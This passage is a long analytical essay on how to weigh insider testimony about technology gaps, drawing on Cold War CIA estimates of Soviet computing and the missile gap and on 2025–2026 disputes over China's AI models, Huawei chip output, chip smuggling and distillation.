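| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 |
| Large software systems | 5–10 |
| Mainframes | 7–8 |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 |

The supercomputer figure comes from two dates. An American company delivered the first commercial supercomputer in 1976, and the CIA did not expect a Soviet one before 1985.

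Comparing first deliveries understates the lag of a country whose factories then produce few machines, or bad ones. The analysts thought the American lead would grow by several years if they could include volume and quality. For mainframes they estimated about four more years, which makes the lag 11 or 12 years. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the analysts suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000.

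Counting machines could also make the Soviets look more advanced than they were. The CIA estimated that they had built five to ten of their top Elbrus computers a year since 1979, while the American company Cray had delivered an average of seven supercomputers a year. By that count the two countries were about level. But nearly all the Elbrus machines known to one CIA source had only one of a possible ten processors, and the CIA did not class the model as a supercomputer.

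For tape drives, the same paper measures the lag up to the mid-1980s rather than to the first delivery of an equivalent Soviet-bloc drive. The best Soviet-bloc drives at that time matched drives that IBM had first released in 1966, and the analysts called this an 18-year differential. The lag in first deliveries may have been shorter.

The two documents also seem to differ on whether the gap was closing. The agencies behind the 1983 estimate thought the overall gap would narrow further, while the CIA's computer analysts thought the American lead in computers would slightly increase. Both could be right, because the estimate covered many fields besides computers, and the agencies also doubted that the Soviets would keep up in computers. In microelectronics, the making of chips, the agencies reported that the Soviet lag had shrunk from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to perhaps three to five.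 That agrees fairly well with the CIA's later figure of four to six years for microprocessors.

The Pentagon published its own comparison every year, as a chart of 20 technologies. Each was marked as an area of American superiority, equality or Soviet superiority, and some had an arrow to show which way the balance was moving. The CIA's *Two Variants of Unclassified Comparison of Soviet Union and the US* (1986) contains a version of the chart and a typed list based on it. The list puts the United States ahead in 15 of the 20 fields, including computers and software, though all the arrows except one pointed toward equality. An official could use the same chart to reassure Congress about the current balance or alarm it about the trend.

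Computers and software had one line out of 20 on the chart, the same as optics, though nearly every other field depended on them. A CIA official who passed the chart on went beyond its marks and concluded that the Soviets probably couldn't support a space-based missile defense program, because lasers and power sources were not enough without computers and sensors.

The gap was widest when measured by machines in use. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987) records the findings of experts who met in November 1986 at the invitation of the director of central intelligence. They put Soviet information technology five to ten years or more behind the West's, and its use even further behind. Soviet industry had "islands of automation". The Soviets had made almost no personal computers before the mid-1980s and planned to produce 1.1 million by 1990. Wellman (1989), in *A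 Chip in the Curtain*, counted more than 38 million computers of all types in the United States at the end of 1987. The Soviet target was less than 3 percent of that number.

### Strong rockets and weak chips

Despite being this far behind, the Soviet Union had working ICBMs, and its chess program Kaissa won the first World Computer Chess Championship in 1974. Both facts made Americans wonder whether they had misjudged Soviet computing.

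The missiles are the easier case. According to the CIA, Soviet engineers made up for unreliable parts by putting three computers on board each missile, where the American Minuteman and MX had one. Suppose that each computer fails on 5 percent of flights, that failures are independent, and that the missile needs two of the three. The probability p of a single failure then gives a probability of losing the missile of

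3p² − 2p³ = 0.0075 − 0.00025 ≈ 0.7 percent.

So three computers that each fail 5 percent of the time can be more reliable together than one that fails 1 percent of the time. The 5 percent is only an illustration, and real failures are not fully independent, but the CIA reported the same pattern in Soviet test flights, where individual computers had failed but none of these failures had caused the loss of a mission.

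Soviet designers were also cautious. They tended to avoid the complicated multipurpose weapons that Americans liked, which could not work without computers. The CIA's analysts could not tell whether Soviet weapons made few demands on computers because the designers preferred simple weapons or because they knew how weak their computers were, and thought it was probably both. They believed the Soviets had enough computers for high-priority, low-volume military projects, which need far fewer chips than an economy does.

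The speed of modernization helped as well. The agencies behind the National Intelligence Council's document estimated that the Soviets moved computer technology into deployed systems six years faster, on average, than the Americans. As a rough calculation:

lag in deployed weapons ≈ lag in technology − years saved in deployment

If Soviet technology lagged by five years, the computers in a new Soviet weapon would be about as modern as those in a new American one, but if it lagged by 15 years, they would still be nine years behind. The agencies said only that the faster pace partly offset the American lead. Their figure is also hard to reconcile with the CIA's admission in 1985 that it had no information of a Soviet microprocessor in any specific Soviet military system, though the figure may describe older kinds of computer.

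The compensation did not work for weapons that needed a great deal of computing at once. The agencies expected the lag to hold back Soviet missile defense, antisubmarine warfare and command systems.

Chess differs because a program's strength depends heavily on how it searches. A program that recognizes early which lines of play it can ignore can beat a less efficient program running on a faster machine. Search was one of the fields in which the CIA had found Soviet work as good as American work in 1964. Winning a championship also requires only one computer rather than a whole computer industry.

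In 1984 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense, took up the puzzle in a study of "radical computing". According to a reader's comment on Slashdot (2010), they speculated that the Soviets had made breakthroughs in unusual methods such as symbolic computing and residue arithmetic. Symbolic computing works on formulas instead of numbers, so a machine can simplify a problem before calculating. Residue arithmetic replaces a number with its remainders after division by several small numbers. With 3, 5 and 7, for example, 8 becomes (2, 3, 1) and 9 becomes (0, 4, 2). Multiplying each pair and taking remainders again gives (0, 2, 2), and the only number below 105 with those remainders is 72. Many slow components can share the work because none has to wait for a digit carried from another.

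Such a breakthrough was possible, and *Soviet Computer Technology* gave the Soviets about an even chance of a major one in fields such as optical computing. But the commenter mocked the JASON authors for preferring an exotic explanation to a simple one, and the evidence on missiles supports the commenter. Redundant computers, undemanding designs and priority access to scarce parts explain the missiles without any secret method. A forecaster who sees a rival get impressive results from poor inputs should first check how much of the input those results need.

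### The quarrel over export controls

These estimates mattered because Western governments restricted sales of computers and chip-making equipment to the Soviet bloc, and officials argued over how strict to be. A large lag could support either side, since it might mean that the controls were working, or that the Soviet system was causing the lag and the controls added little.

The case for strict controls rested on how much the Soviets had gained from Western technology. In the 1983 estimate, the agencies called that technology a major factor in Soviet advances in microelectronics and computers since the early 1970s, and judged that further gains would depend largely on getting more of it. The CIA warned that a complete factory or detailed production know-how could close a particular gap, at least for a time. It worried most about software, because a novice could copy a stolen program at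 once, while a Soviet team would need one to four years to work out the design of a stolen microprocessor.

The same analysts also supplied good evidence on the other side. Most of the reasons they listed for the lag were internal to the Soviet Union: rigid planning, secrecy that kept engineers from learning of one another's work, managers who gained nothing by taking risks, and production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality. In the 1970s the Soviets bought an entire Japanese factory that could make 120 million bits a year of plated-wire memory, an early kind of storage. In its first 18 months the factory made fewer than 8 million bits, under 5 percent of its capacity for that period. The CIA attributed the shortfall to poor Soviet metals, not to the Japanese equipment. The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory the same year it handed over the factory.

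One factory for a technology that was being replaced can't settle the question, and the large gain in microelectronics counts against generalizing from it. According to the CIA, the experts who met in 1986 took a middle position. They thought copying was becoming less useful because dense chips were so hard to take apart and reproduce, and that what the Soviets needed most, such as software and systems engineering, was difficult to import without willing Western partners. Export controls limited such partnerships. But the experts thought the United States could get political leverage from Soviet dependence only if its allies acted with it, because its technical advantage over them was shrinking.

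Officials with a stake in the answer also assessed Soviet computing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Red vs. Blue* (1988) reports a discussion among defense officials, including a specialist on Soviet science from the Pentagon office that handled technology security. They agreed that the Soviets had closed or nearly closed the gap in many military technologies, with computers the great exception. The specialist said of the Soviets, "They cannot produce the computers," and added that Soviet schoolchildren were practicing on cardboard keyboards.

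### Which verdicts held up

The 1962 alarm proved wrong by the measure Schlesinger had chosen. By 1970 the USSR had no industries run by self-teaching computers, and its computer output was a twentieth of America's. Wiesner's panel was right to judge the Soviets by what they were doing with data and machines.

The CIA's 1964 verdict on AI research has held up better than the alarm, if it is read as a judgment of ideas. The Soviet chess program Kaissa won a world championship ten years later, which fits that verdict. But it would have been a mistake to infer from good papers that a Soviet AI industry would follow.

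Estimates based on first deliveries got the direction right. The CIA predicted in 1985 that the Soviets would fall further behind in computers during the rest of the decade. The experts of 1986 found that earlier lags had persisted and in places lengthened, and Wellman in 1989 expected the gap to widen. A hobbyist's history of supercomputers at Paralogos likewise describes the successors of the BESM-6 falling further and further behind. Western writers on the subject read much of the same evidence, so these judgments count for less than independent confirmations would. But first deliveries gave far too favorable a picture of how widely computers had spread through the economy, and the production counts of 1971 would have been a better basis for forecasting Soviet productivity.

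The computing figures were a poor guide to military strength, at least for missiles. The agencies' 1983 estimate said in a note to its own table that a lag in a technology did not mean that weapons using it were inadequate for their mission.

The experts of 1986 also forecast that in 1995 the Soviets would probably still be five to ten years behind in information technology. They explicitly assumed that the Communist Party would keep control of the country. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, so the forecast could not be tested, though it was probably sound about computers.

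## Find out what the witness could see

American analysts judged Soviet computing from published papers, copied machines and a few visits. Today's AI insiders have much better evidence, but nearly all of it concerns one part of the contest.

| Insider | Sees well | Sees poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Government official | Intelligence reports, tests of released models, some unreleased American models | Unreleased Chinese models, output of Chinese chip factories |
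| Head of a US laboratory | The laboratory's own unreleased models and its pace of progress | Other companies' unreleased models, Chinese ones above all |
| Chip maker | Its own orders, shipments and direct customers | Where the chips end up, what rivals' factories produce |
| Chinese developer | Its own compute shortage and training methods | What American laboratories have not released |

### Officials and the quarrel over Huawei's chips

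Government scientists can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, as the British and Americans did with models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, but only after its release. Officials can learn about American models sooner. Duncan reports in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* that US officials held back the latest American models for several weeks in 2026 because they feared that hackers would use them. An official may therefore be comparing unreleased American models with Chinese models that are already public. New models from Moonshot and Alibaba surprised many in Washington that July, according to Chow (2026) in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*. Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies the competition at a Washington think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

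Officials have much weaker evidence about Chinese hardware because a chip factory, unlike an open-weight model, can't be downloaded. On June 12, 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House hearing that Huawei's capacity to make its Ascend AI chips that year was "at or below 200,000", and that most or all would go to companies in China. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him directly, and Bloomberg's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) gives the same figure. Kessler added that China was catching up quickly.

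A week earlier Kessler's superior, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, had also said 200,000. But according to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025), his number covered advanced chips in general, including those for smartphones. Huawei sells millions of phones with its own advanced chips, so 200,000 can hardly be right for both AI chips and all advanced chips. The two men probably drew on one departmental estimate, which either Lutnick or a reporter described loosely. If so, their agreement gives a forecaster no independent confirmation.

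By December 2025, President Trump had decided to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) quotes a person familiar with the deliberations as saying he did so because Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance. Tom's Hardware reports that White House officials also expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, at least ten times Kessler's figure for 2025. Earlier reports had put planned production at 600,000.

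John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), wrote to Lutnick to dispute the reported assessment and ask for the evidence behind it. His letter shows how officials could have reached such different views of one company. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system outperforms Nvidia's NVL72, but it uses 384 chips to Nvidia's 72. The research company TechInsights had found that the critical components of Huawei's 910C chip came from Taiwan and South Korea, and TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, had produced nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company. Counting the chips Huawei can finish from its stockpile of foreign parts, which will run out, gives a far higher number than counting what Chinese factories can make.

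Huawei's chief executive could presumably settle the matter. He told Chinese state media that the US was exaggerating Huawei's achievements in chips, according to a Reuters report that Moolenaar cites, published two days before Kessler testified.

Outside estimates are closer to Kessler's than to the White House's. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, deliberately used a figure for Huawei's 2025 output that was far too high, 800,000 chips, which it described as double the highest public estimate. In June 2026 David Feith, a former State Department and National Security Council official, cited an estimate for 2026 from another think tank, the Institute for Progress, of the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. He also said, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026), that Nvidia's leading chips were five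 to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. If that ratio holds for the B300, the estimate comes to between 310,000 (62,000 × 5) and about 1.3 million (160,000 × 8) Huawei chips. Even the top of that range is short of a few million.

This tenfold disagreement matters less for national AI standing than its size suggests. CFR calculated that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, they would supply about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's output. A forecaster can be confident that American companies have far more compute without resolving the dispute.

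### What a chip maker knows about its chips

Jensen Huang knows what Nvidia ships and to whom, but he may not know what happens to the chips afterwards. In June 2025 David Sacks dismissed fears of smuggling, arguing that the server racks are eight feet tall, weigh two tons and are easy to track, as TrendForce reported. In December 2026 Huang acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had got advanced Nvidia chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

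Most of the questions were about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writes that Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, and that Megaspeed kept getting Nvidia chips from Nvidia's other customers. Huang told senators that he probably became aware of possible smuggling around 2025. They repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire writes that Huang "could not, or would not" tell them.

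In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that he, like the senators, had seen recent media reports. So on this point, the head of the company that designed the chips was relying partly on the news. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, reports that lawmakers also asked about Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. That relationship bears on what he might have learned outside company records.

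Records may show whether Huang's account is right. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator has demanded the letters in which the Commerce Department may have warned Nvidia. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) compares his testimony with his earlier statements. No comparable records exist for checking a remark like "nanoseconds behind". In his post, Huang learned a great deal about Nvidia's chips and what Chinese customers wanted to buy, but little about the inside of Huawei's factories.

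The missing chips make a large difference to estimates of China's compute. Feith cited independent analysts who think that smugglers took the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips to China through 2025. Their median, about 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total compute, so the other two thirds come to about 1.3 million. If that part is right, the smuggled share is

290,000 / (290,000 + 1,320,000) ≈ 18 percent

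at the low end and, by the same sum, about 55 percent at the high end. An analyst who relied on legal sales and Chinese production could be missing anything from a fifth of China's compute to more than half. Chinese companies have also rented American chips in data centers abroad, and those appear in no count of chips inside China. In November 2026 the US government prohibited them from renting large quantities of chips that they may not buy.

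### American laboratories and their unreleased models

When Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that Chinese models were six months behind, he knew Google DeepMind's unreleased models. Few listeners could tell whether his six months included them. The two ways of counting give different lags because companies hold finished models back for different lengths of time:

lag inside the laboratories = lag between releases + American holding time − Chinese holding time

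Suppose a Chinese company releases a model five months after an American company releases one of equal ability. If the American company held its model for three months before release and the Chinese company held its model for one, the Chinese company reached that level seven months after the American company did. US officials delayed American releases in 2026, which would have shortened the lag between public releases by up to several weeks even if no Chinese laboratory had improved.

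Outsiders rarely get to check what a laboratory has not released. The best recent attempt is by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the work. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speed-up of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent.

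The benchmark evidence on its own was less clear. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

Readers cannot check how METR got from this evidence to its estimate. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable motive, because a laboratory that published the best proof of its lead would help its rivals close it. So a forecaster should expect even an honest laboratory head to make claims without showing the evidence, and can't take the secrecy as a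 sign of either strength or bluff. Even METR, which had access to the redacted evidence, was left with some doubt, because much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The evaluators also saw how a company's public wording can differ from its private wording. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two, called that more likely too high than too low, and added that it was plausible the company exceeded two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public sentence was true of that number, but a reader would not have guessed how close it was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's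 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Some outside evaluators get less access than eleven weeks inside the company. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, all supplied by Anthropic. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the text.

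METR's estimate covers a single American company, so it can't show how far behind China is, but it does bear on how the lag could change. Suppose a Chinese developer starts the year six months behind and keeps improving at the old pace, while the leader doubles its pace. After a year the Chinese developer has made twelve months of progress at the old pace. The first six months of that progress bring it to where the leader was at the start of the year. The leader covered the other six in three months, so the Chinese developer is now where the leader was three months into the year, or nine months behind. If the leader's pace had risen only 1.3 times, the lag would be about 7.4 months, and if it had tripled, ten. Across METR's whole range of uncertainty, the lag after a year varies by less than three months. The doubtful assumption is that the Chinese developer's pace stays the same.

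### What Chinese developers admit

The heads of Chinese AI labs have spoken pessimistically about their own side. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was less than a 20 percent chance that any Chinese company would overtake companies like OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. He explained that OpenAI could devote a great deal of compute to next-generation research, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, told the same conference that the gap might be widening, despite the excitement over Chinese open-weight models.

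Lin knew firsthand how much compute Alibaba had and what it was used for. What he said about OpenAI was a well-informed outsider's inference, and so was Tang's suspicion about the gap. Later tests gave Tang mixed support. In May 2026 CAISI found a widening gap, and that summer AISI found a narrowing one in hacking. Lin's 20 percent doesn't measure a lag, so someone could accept it and still believe that Chinese models will stay two months behind for years.

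The most useful testimony is about compute, since it comes from people who have to work with the shortage. Feith said that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had all publicly described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint. Duncan reported that in July 2026, days after Kimi K3 appeared, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to preserve resources for existing customers. A company gives up revenue by turning customers away, so this is better evidence of a shortage than a public complaint. But it shows a shortage of compute for running a model, and Moonshot could still have had enough to train the next one.

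### Distillation: the same score, two explanations

Insiders can agree on every test result and still disagree about what Chinese companies could achieve by themselves, because test results don't show how much of a model's ability came from distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model acquires some of the stronger model's abilities for much less than it would cost to develop them from scratch.

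In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Feith had called such distillation mass theft of intellectual property in his testimony that June, and in talks in July Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Both descriptions have some basis. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models.

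How much distillation has helped is harder to establish. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) cites an unnamed US official who said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

Neither side sees all the evidence. An American company can see that certain accounts are sending its model suspicious numbers of questions, but not what their users do with the answers. A Chinese engineer knows what went into the training, and may know how much worse the model was without those answers, but has no reason to publish that. The agencies may have intelligence from both sides, but the unnamed official was passing on Washington's view and may not have examined the evidence personally. The people close to the Chinese developers probably knew more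 about the size of the effect, though they might also have wanted to protect the companies' reputations.

The disagreement matters most for forecasts. Take a Chinese developer that is six months behind and has been keeping pace with the leader, and suppose that a share s of its progress comes from distillation. If American companies managed to stop distillation entirely and the developer found no substitute, a year later its lag would be

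6 + 12s months.

The lag grows to 8.4 months if s is 0.2 and to 13.2 months if s is 0.6. So two officials can agree that the lag is six months today, yet only the one who believes in the larger share will expect a crackdown to restore a comfortable lead. Distillation also weakens the assumption behind the earlier nine-month calculation, because if Chinese developers learn from American models, part of any American acceleration will reach them too.

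A forecaster predicting a near-term benchmark score can mostly ignore how much of China's progress comes from distillation, because a distilled ability counts as much on a test as any other. The share matters for questions about whether China could take the lead, since a company cannot copy abilities that no one else has yet. It also matters for any question whose answer depends on American companies cutting off access to their models. The best evidence of the share would be a comparison of Chinese progress before and after they did so effectively.

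### Questions for any witness

*Did the speaker observe this, or hear it from someone?* Kessler introduced the 200,000 figure as "our assessment", which suggests that other people did the counting. The White House's "few million" passed from officials to an unnamed person to a reporter before it reached the public. But Lin was describing a compute budget he worked with. An insider can know one subject firsthand and another only from the news, as Huang did with shipments and Megaspeed respectively, so it's best to ask this question about each claim separately.

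*When does the speaker's evidence end?* A statement's evidence can be much older than the statement. METR published a week after its staff finished work at Anthropic, so its evidence was recent. Anthropic's August risk report described models that existed in mid-July. An official who spoke in late July 2026 from a briefing prepared in June would have missed the releases from Moonshot and Alibaba, and could have sounded just as confident as someone who knew about them.

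*Has the speaker seen one side of the comparison, or both?* The error in a lag depends on how well the speaker knows when each side reached the level in question. Suppose an American laboratory head can date the laboratory's own achievement to within half a month but the equivalent Chinese one only to within three. If the errors are independent, the error in the lag is

√(0.5² + 3²) ≈ 3.04 months.

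Perfect knowledge of the American side would only reduce that to 3. To improve on the laboratory head's estimate, a forecaster needs someone who knows more about the Chinese side, even if that person has never seen an unreleased American model.

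## The missile gap: one body of evidence, several estimates

Knowing what each insider could see doesn't settle a disagreement between insiders who saw the same things. From 1957 to 1961, American intelligence agencies disagreed about how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, which could strike one superpower from the other's territory) the Soviet Union had or soon would have. The agencies worked from nearly the same evidence, met in the same committees and signed the same National Intelligence Estimates. In June 1961, their estimates of how many missiles the Soviets could fire that summer still ranged from "a few" to at least 120. The true number, not counting the test range, was four.

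Americans called the lead they feared the "missile gap". Howard Stoertz, a Soviet specialist on the staff that drafted the estimates, wrote in a 1968 paper that the agencies had shared all their evidence and invited dissents. The paper is now part of the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). There was at least one exception. The Air Force kept a list of suspected launch sites largely to itself until an interagency committee asked for it in early 1960, according to a history by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. But the sharpest disagreements came after the Air Force shared the list, so secrecy between agencies can't explain them.

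### Five estimates in four years

In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, the agencies moved up their estimate of when the Soviets would have a first ICBM force, from 1960 or 1961 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957). A first force meant ten missiles with trained crews at finished launch sites. In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), the agencies judged that the Soviets could have 500 missiles two or at most three years after that, between mid-1960 and mid-1962. (Stoertz's paper gives mid-1961 as the latest date, which allows only two years.) No agency dissented from the figure of 500.

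In February 1960 the agencies switched from estimating how many missiles the Soviets could have to estimating how many they probably would have on launchers, the pads and equipment needed for firing. Their conclusions, now published by the State Department as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, put the number at 140 to 200 for mid-1961. The Army and Navy chose the bottom of that range, while the State Department, the Joint Staff and the Air Force leaned toward the top.

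By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a range. They drew up three possible Soviet programs, and most agencies picked whichever they thought closest to the truth. According to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the CIA director, Allen Dulles, chose the program with 400 launchers in mid-1963, the Air Force chose the one with 700, and the Army and Navy chose the one with 200. Parkinson and Potter counted 36 dissenting footnotes.

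The next estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961), contains four positions on how many launchers the Soviets already had. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows that by September every agency but the Air Force accepted a figure of 10 to 25.

The table compares these estimates with the number of launchers that analysts later concluded the Soviets had. The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

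| Estimate made | For | CIA director | State | Army and Navy | Air Force | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1962 | up to 500 possible | same | same | same | 4 to 38 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | nearer 200 | about 140 | 185 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 150 | nearer 200 | 50 | 200 | 4 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | 75–125 | "a few" | at least 120 | 4 |
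| September 1961 | the present | 10–25 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 350–450 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | 400–700 | 200 | 700 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 200–450 | 100–200 | 550 | 91 |
| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75–125 | 75–125 | 75–125 | 250 | 91 |

The September estimate of 10 to 25 includes launchers at the test range and the actual figure of four apparently doesn't, so the difference between them is smaller than it looks.

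The disagreement grew during the months when the agencies pooled the most evidence. In February 1960 the Air Force's estimate of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was about 1.3 times the Army's. That spring a joint working group examined about 95 suspected missile sites. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. It called none of the others probable, four possible and 12 undetermined, and it doubted or rejected the rest. In *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981), a National Security Agency analyst recalled that this finding contradicted the standing estimate of 35 missiles on launchers by mid-1960. In August, after reading the same report, the Army and Navy cut their estimate for mid-1961 from about 140 to 50, while the Air Force raised its own from 185 to 200, four times as many.

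### Firm evidence and fragmentary evidence

Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, explained the difficulty in a February 1961 note among the CIA papers. He wrote it to prepare Dulles for briefings to Congress. The agencies had hard evidence that the Soviets had developed an ICBM, because they monitored its test flights and had photographed the test range. They were confident that they detected virtually all successful launches, and from these they could work out the missile's range, propulsion and guidance and the probable weight of its nose cone. But the evidence on how many missiles the Soviets were making and deploying was "fragmentary and equivocal". Kent said the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the threat too serious to leave them out.

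The firm evidence did move the estimates. A panel of missile engineers who advised Dulles had expected 20 to 30 Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959. When it met again in late August 1959, it learned of only 15. It concluded that the Soviets were working at a deliberate pace, not in the rush the agencies had suspected in 1957, and even the Air Force accepted this.

But the tests left the number of deployed missiles open. In June 1961 the agencies set out three histories that fitted the same test record:

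- The Soviets had finished the missile first and designed its field launch sites afterwards, so they would have deployed almost nothing before early 1961.
- They had developed the missile and its launch sites together, and their force had grown steadily since early 1960.
- They had deployed a few missiles early in 1960 and begun a larger second phase in 1961.

Each history resembled what the Soviets had done with some earlier missile, so past practice couldn't decide between them.

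Evidence about factories was weaker still. The agencies calculated that one large plant, gradually increasing production to 10 or 15 missiles a month, could have built 200 to 300 by mid-1961, of which 125 to 200 would have gone to operational units. But they had not identified the plant, and they admitted that the Soviets might have more than one plant or a different production rate.

They therefore relied on judgments about what Soviet leaders wanted. The CIA text lists what various forces could do in a single salvo. About 50 launchers would give high assurance of hitting each of the 25 main American metropolitan areas. About 100 would threaten the bases of the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, and about 200 would also threaten the less protected American missile sites. An analyst who thought the Soviets wanted only to deter an attack could settle on a low estimate, but one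 who thought they wanted to be able to win a war needed a high one.

### Two readings of a failed search

By June 1961 the agencies had analyzed about 100 suspected areas and still could not positively identify a single launch site away from the test range. The Army and Navy argued that this "near absence of evidence of deployment" strengthened the conclusion that there were few or none. In 1960 the Army had complained that its colleagues overestimated Soviet missile strength because they dismissed "negative indications" as insufficient.

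The Army and Navy had reasons to think that a real program would have been visible. The Soviet missile weighed 450,000 to 500,000 pounds, about twice as much as the American Atlas. It could not hold its fuel for long, and it depended on railways. Its launchers required heavy construction, which they believed American intelligence would have noticed. The Soviets also normally built a trial launch site at the test range before or alongside the first field sites, and no such site had appeared for the ICBM until 1960.

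CIA analysts had made a similar calculation for larger forces. Roland Inlow, chief of the CIA's Guided Missiles Branch, used what American contractors had said about building missile sites at home to estimate that 500 operational missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Gaps in aerial photography could explain why nobody had seen a launch pad, but not why nobody had noticed an effort of that size.

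The Air Force's intelligence chief attributed the low figures to "extreme security measures which have obscured the broad scope" of the Soviet program. This concern was reasonable, since the Soviets withheld even the names of their test ranges, moved missile equipment at night, and gave missile troops false addresses for personal telegrams. The Air Force said that it had good evidence of missiles in six areas, was studying about 20 more, and could not expect to identify more than a small part of the program. It also argued that the Soviets were determined to dominate the world, knew that they needed clear military superiority to do it, and would therefore build missiles as fast as they could.

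One sentence in the Air Force dissent weakens it. If some of the suspected areas proved to be mistakes, the intelligence chief wrote, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them". He was treating confirmed sites as evidence for a large force without letting rejected sites lower his estimate.

Dulles's position was between these two. In the text he submitted, he gave both explanations, poor coverage and small deployment, and conceded that the agencies could not tell which was right. He wrote that good evidence supported two to four sites, and estimated a total of 10 to 15 site complexes, each with several launchers. The Air Force thought there were 10 to 15 complexes in its six areas alone. If those had held all 120 of the launchers it estimated, each complex would have had 8 to 12. The CIA's estimate works out to 5 to 7 per complex, from 50 launchers at 10 complexes to 100 at 15.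 So part of the difference between the two estimates came from guesses about the layout of sites that neither agency had seen.

The State Department's intelligence chief put the probable force at 75 to 125 launchers. He argued that the text should also tell policymakers the largest force the evidence allowed, which he put at 200, but he said that a force of that size was definitely less likely than one half as large. Quoted without that remark, his 200 would have sounded like the most alarming estimate.

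### What a failed search is worth

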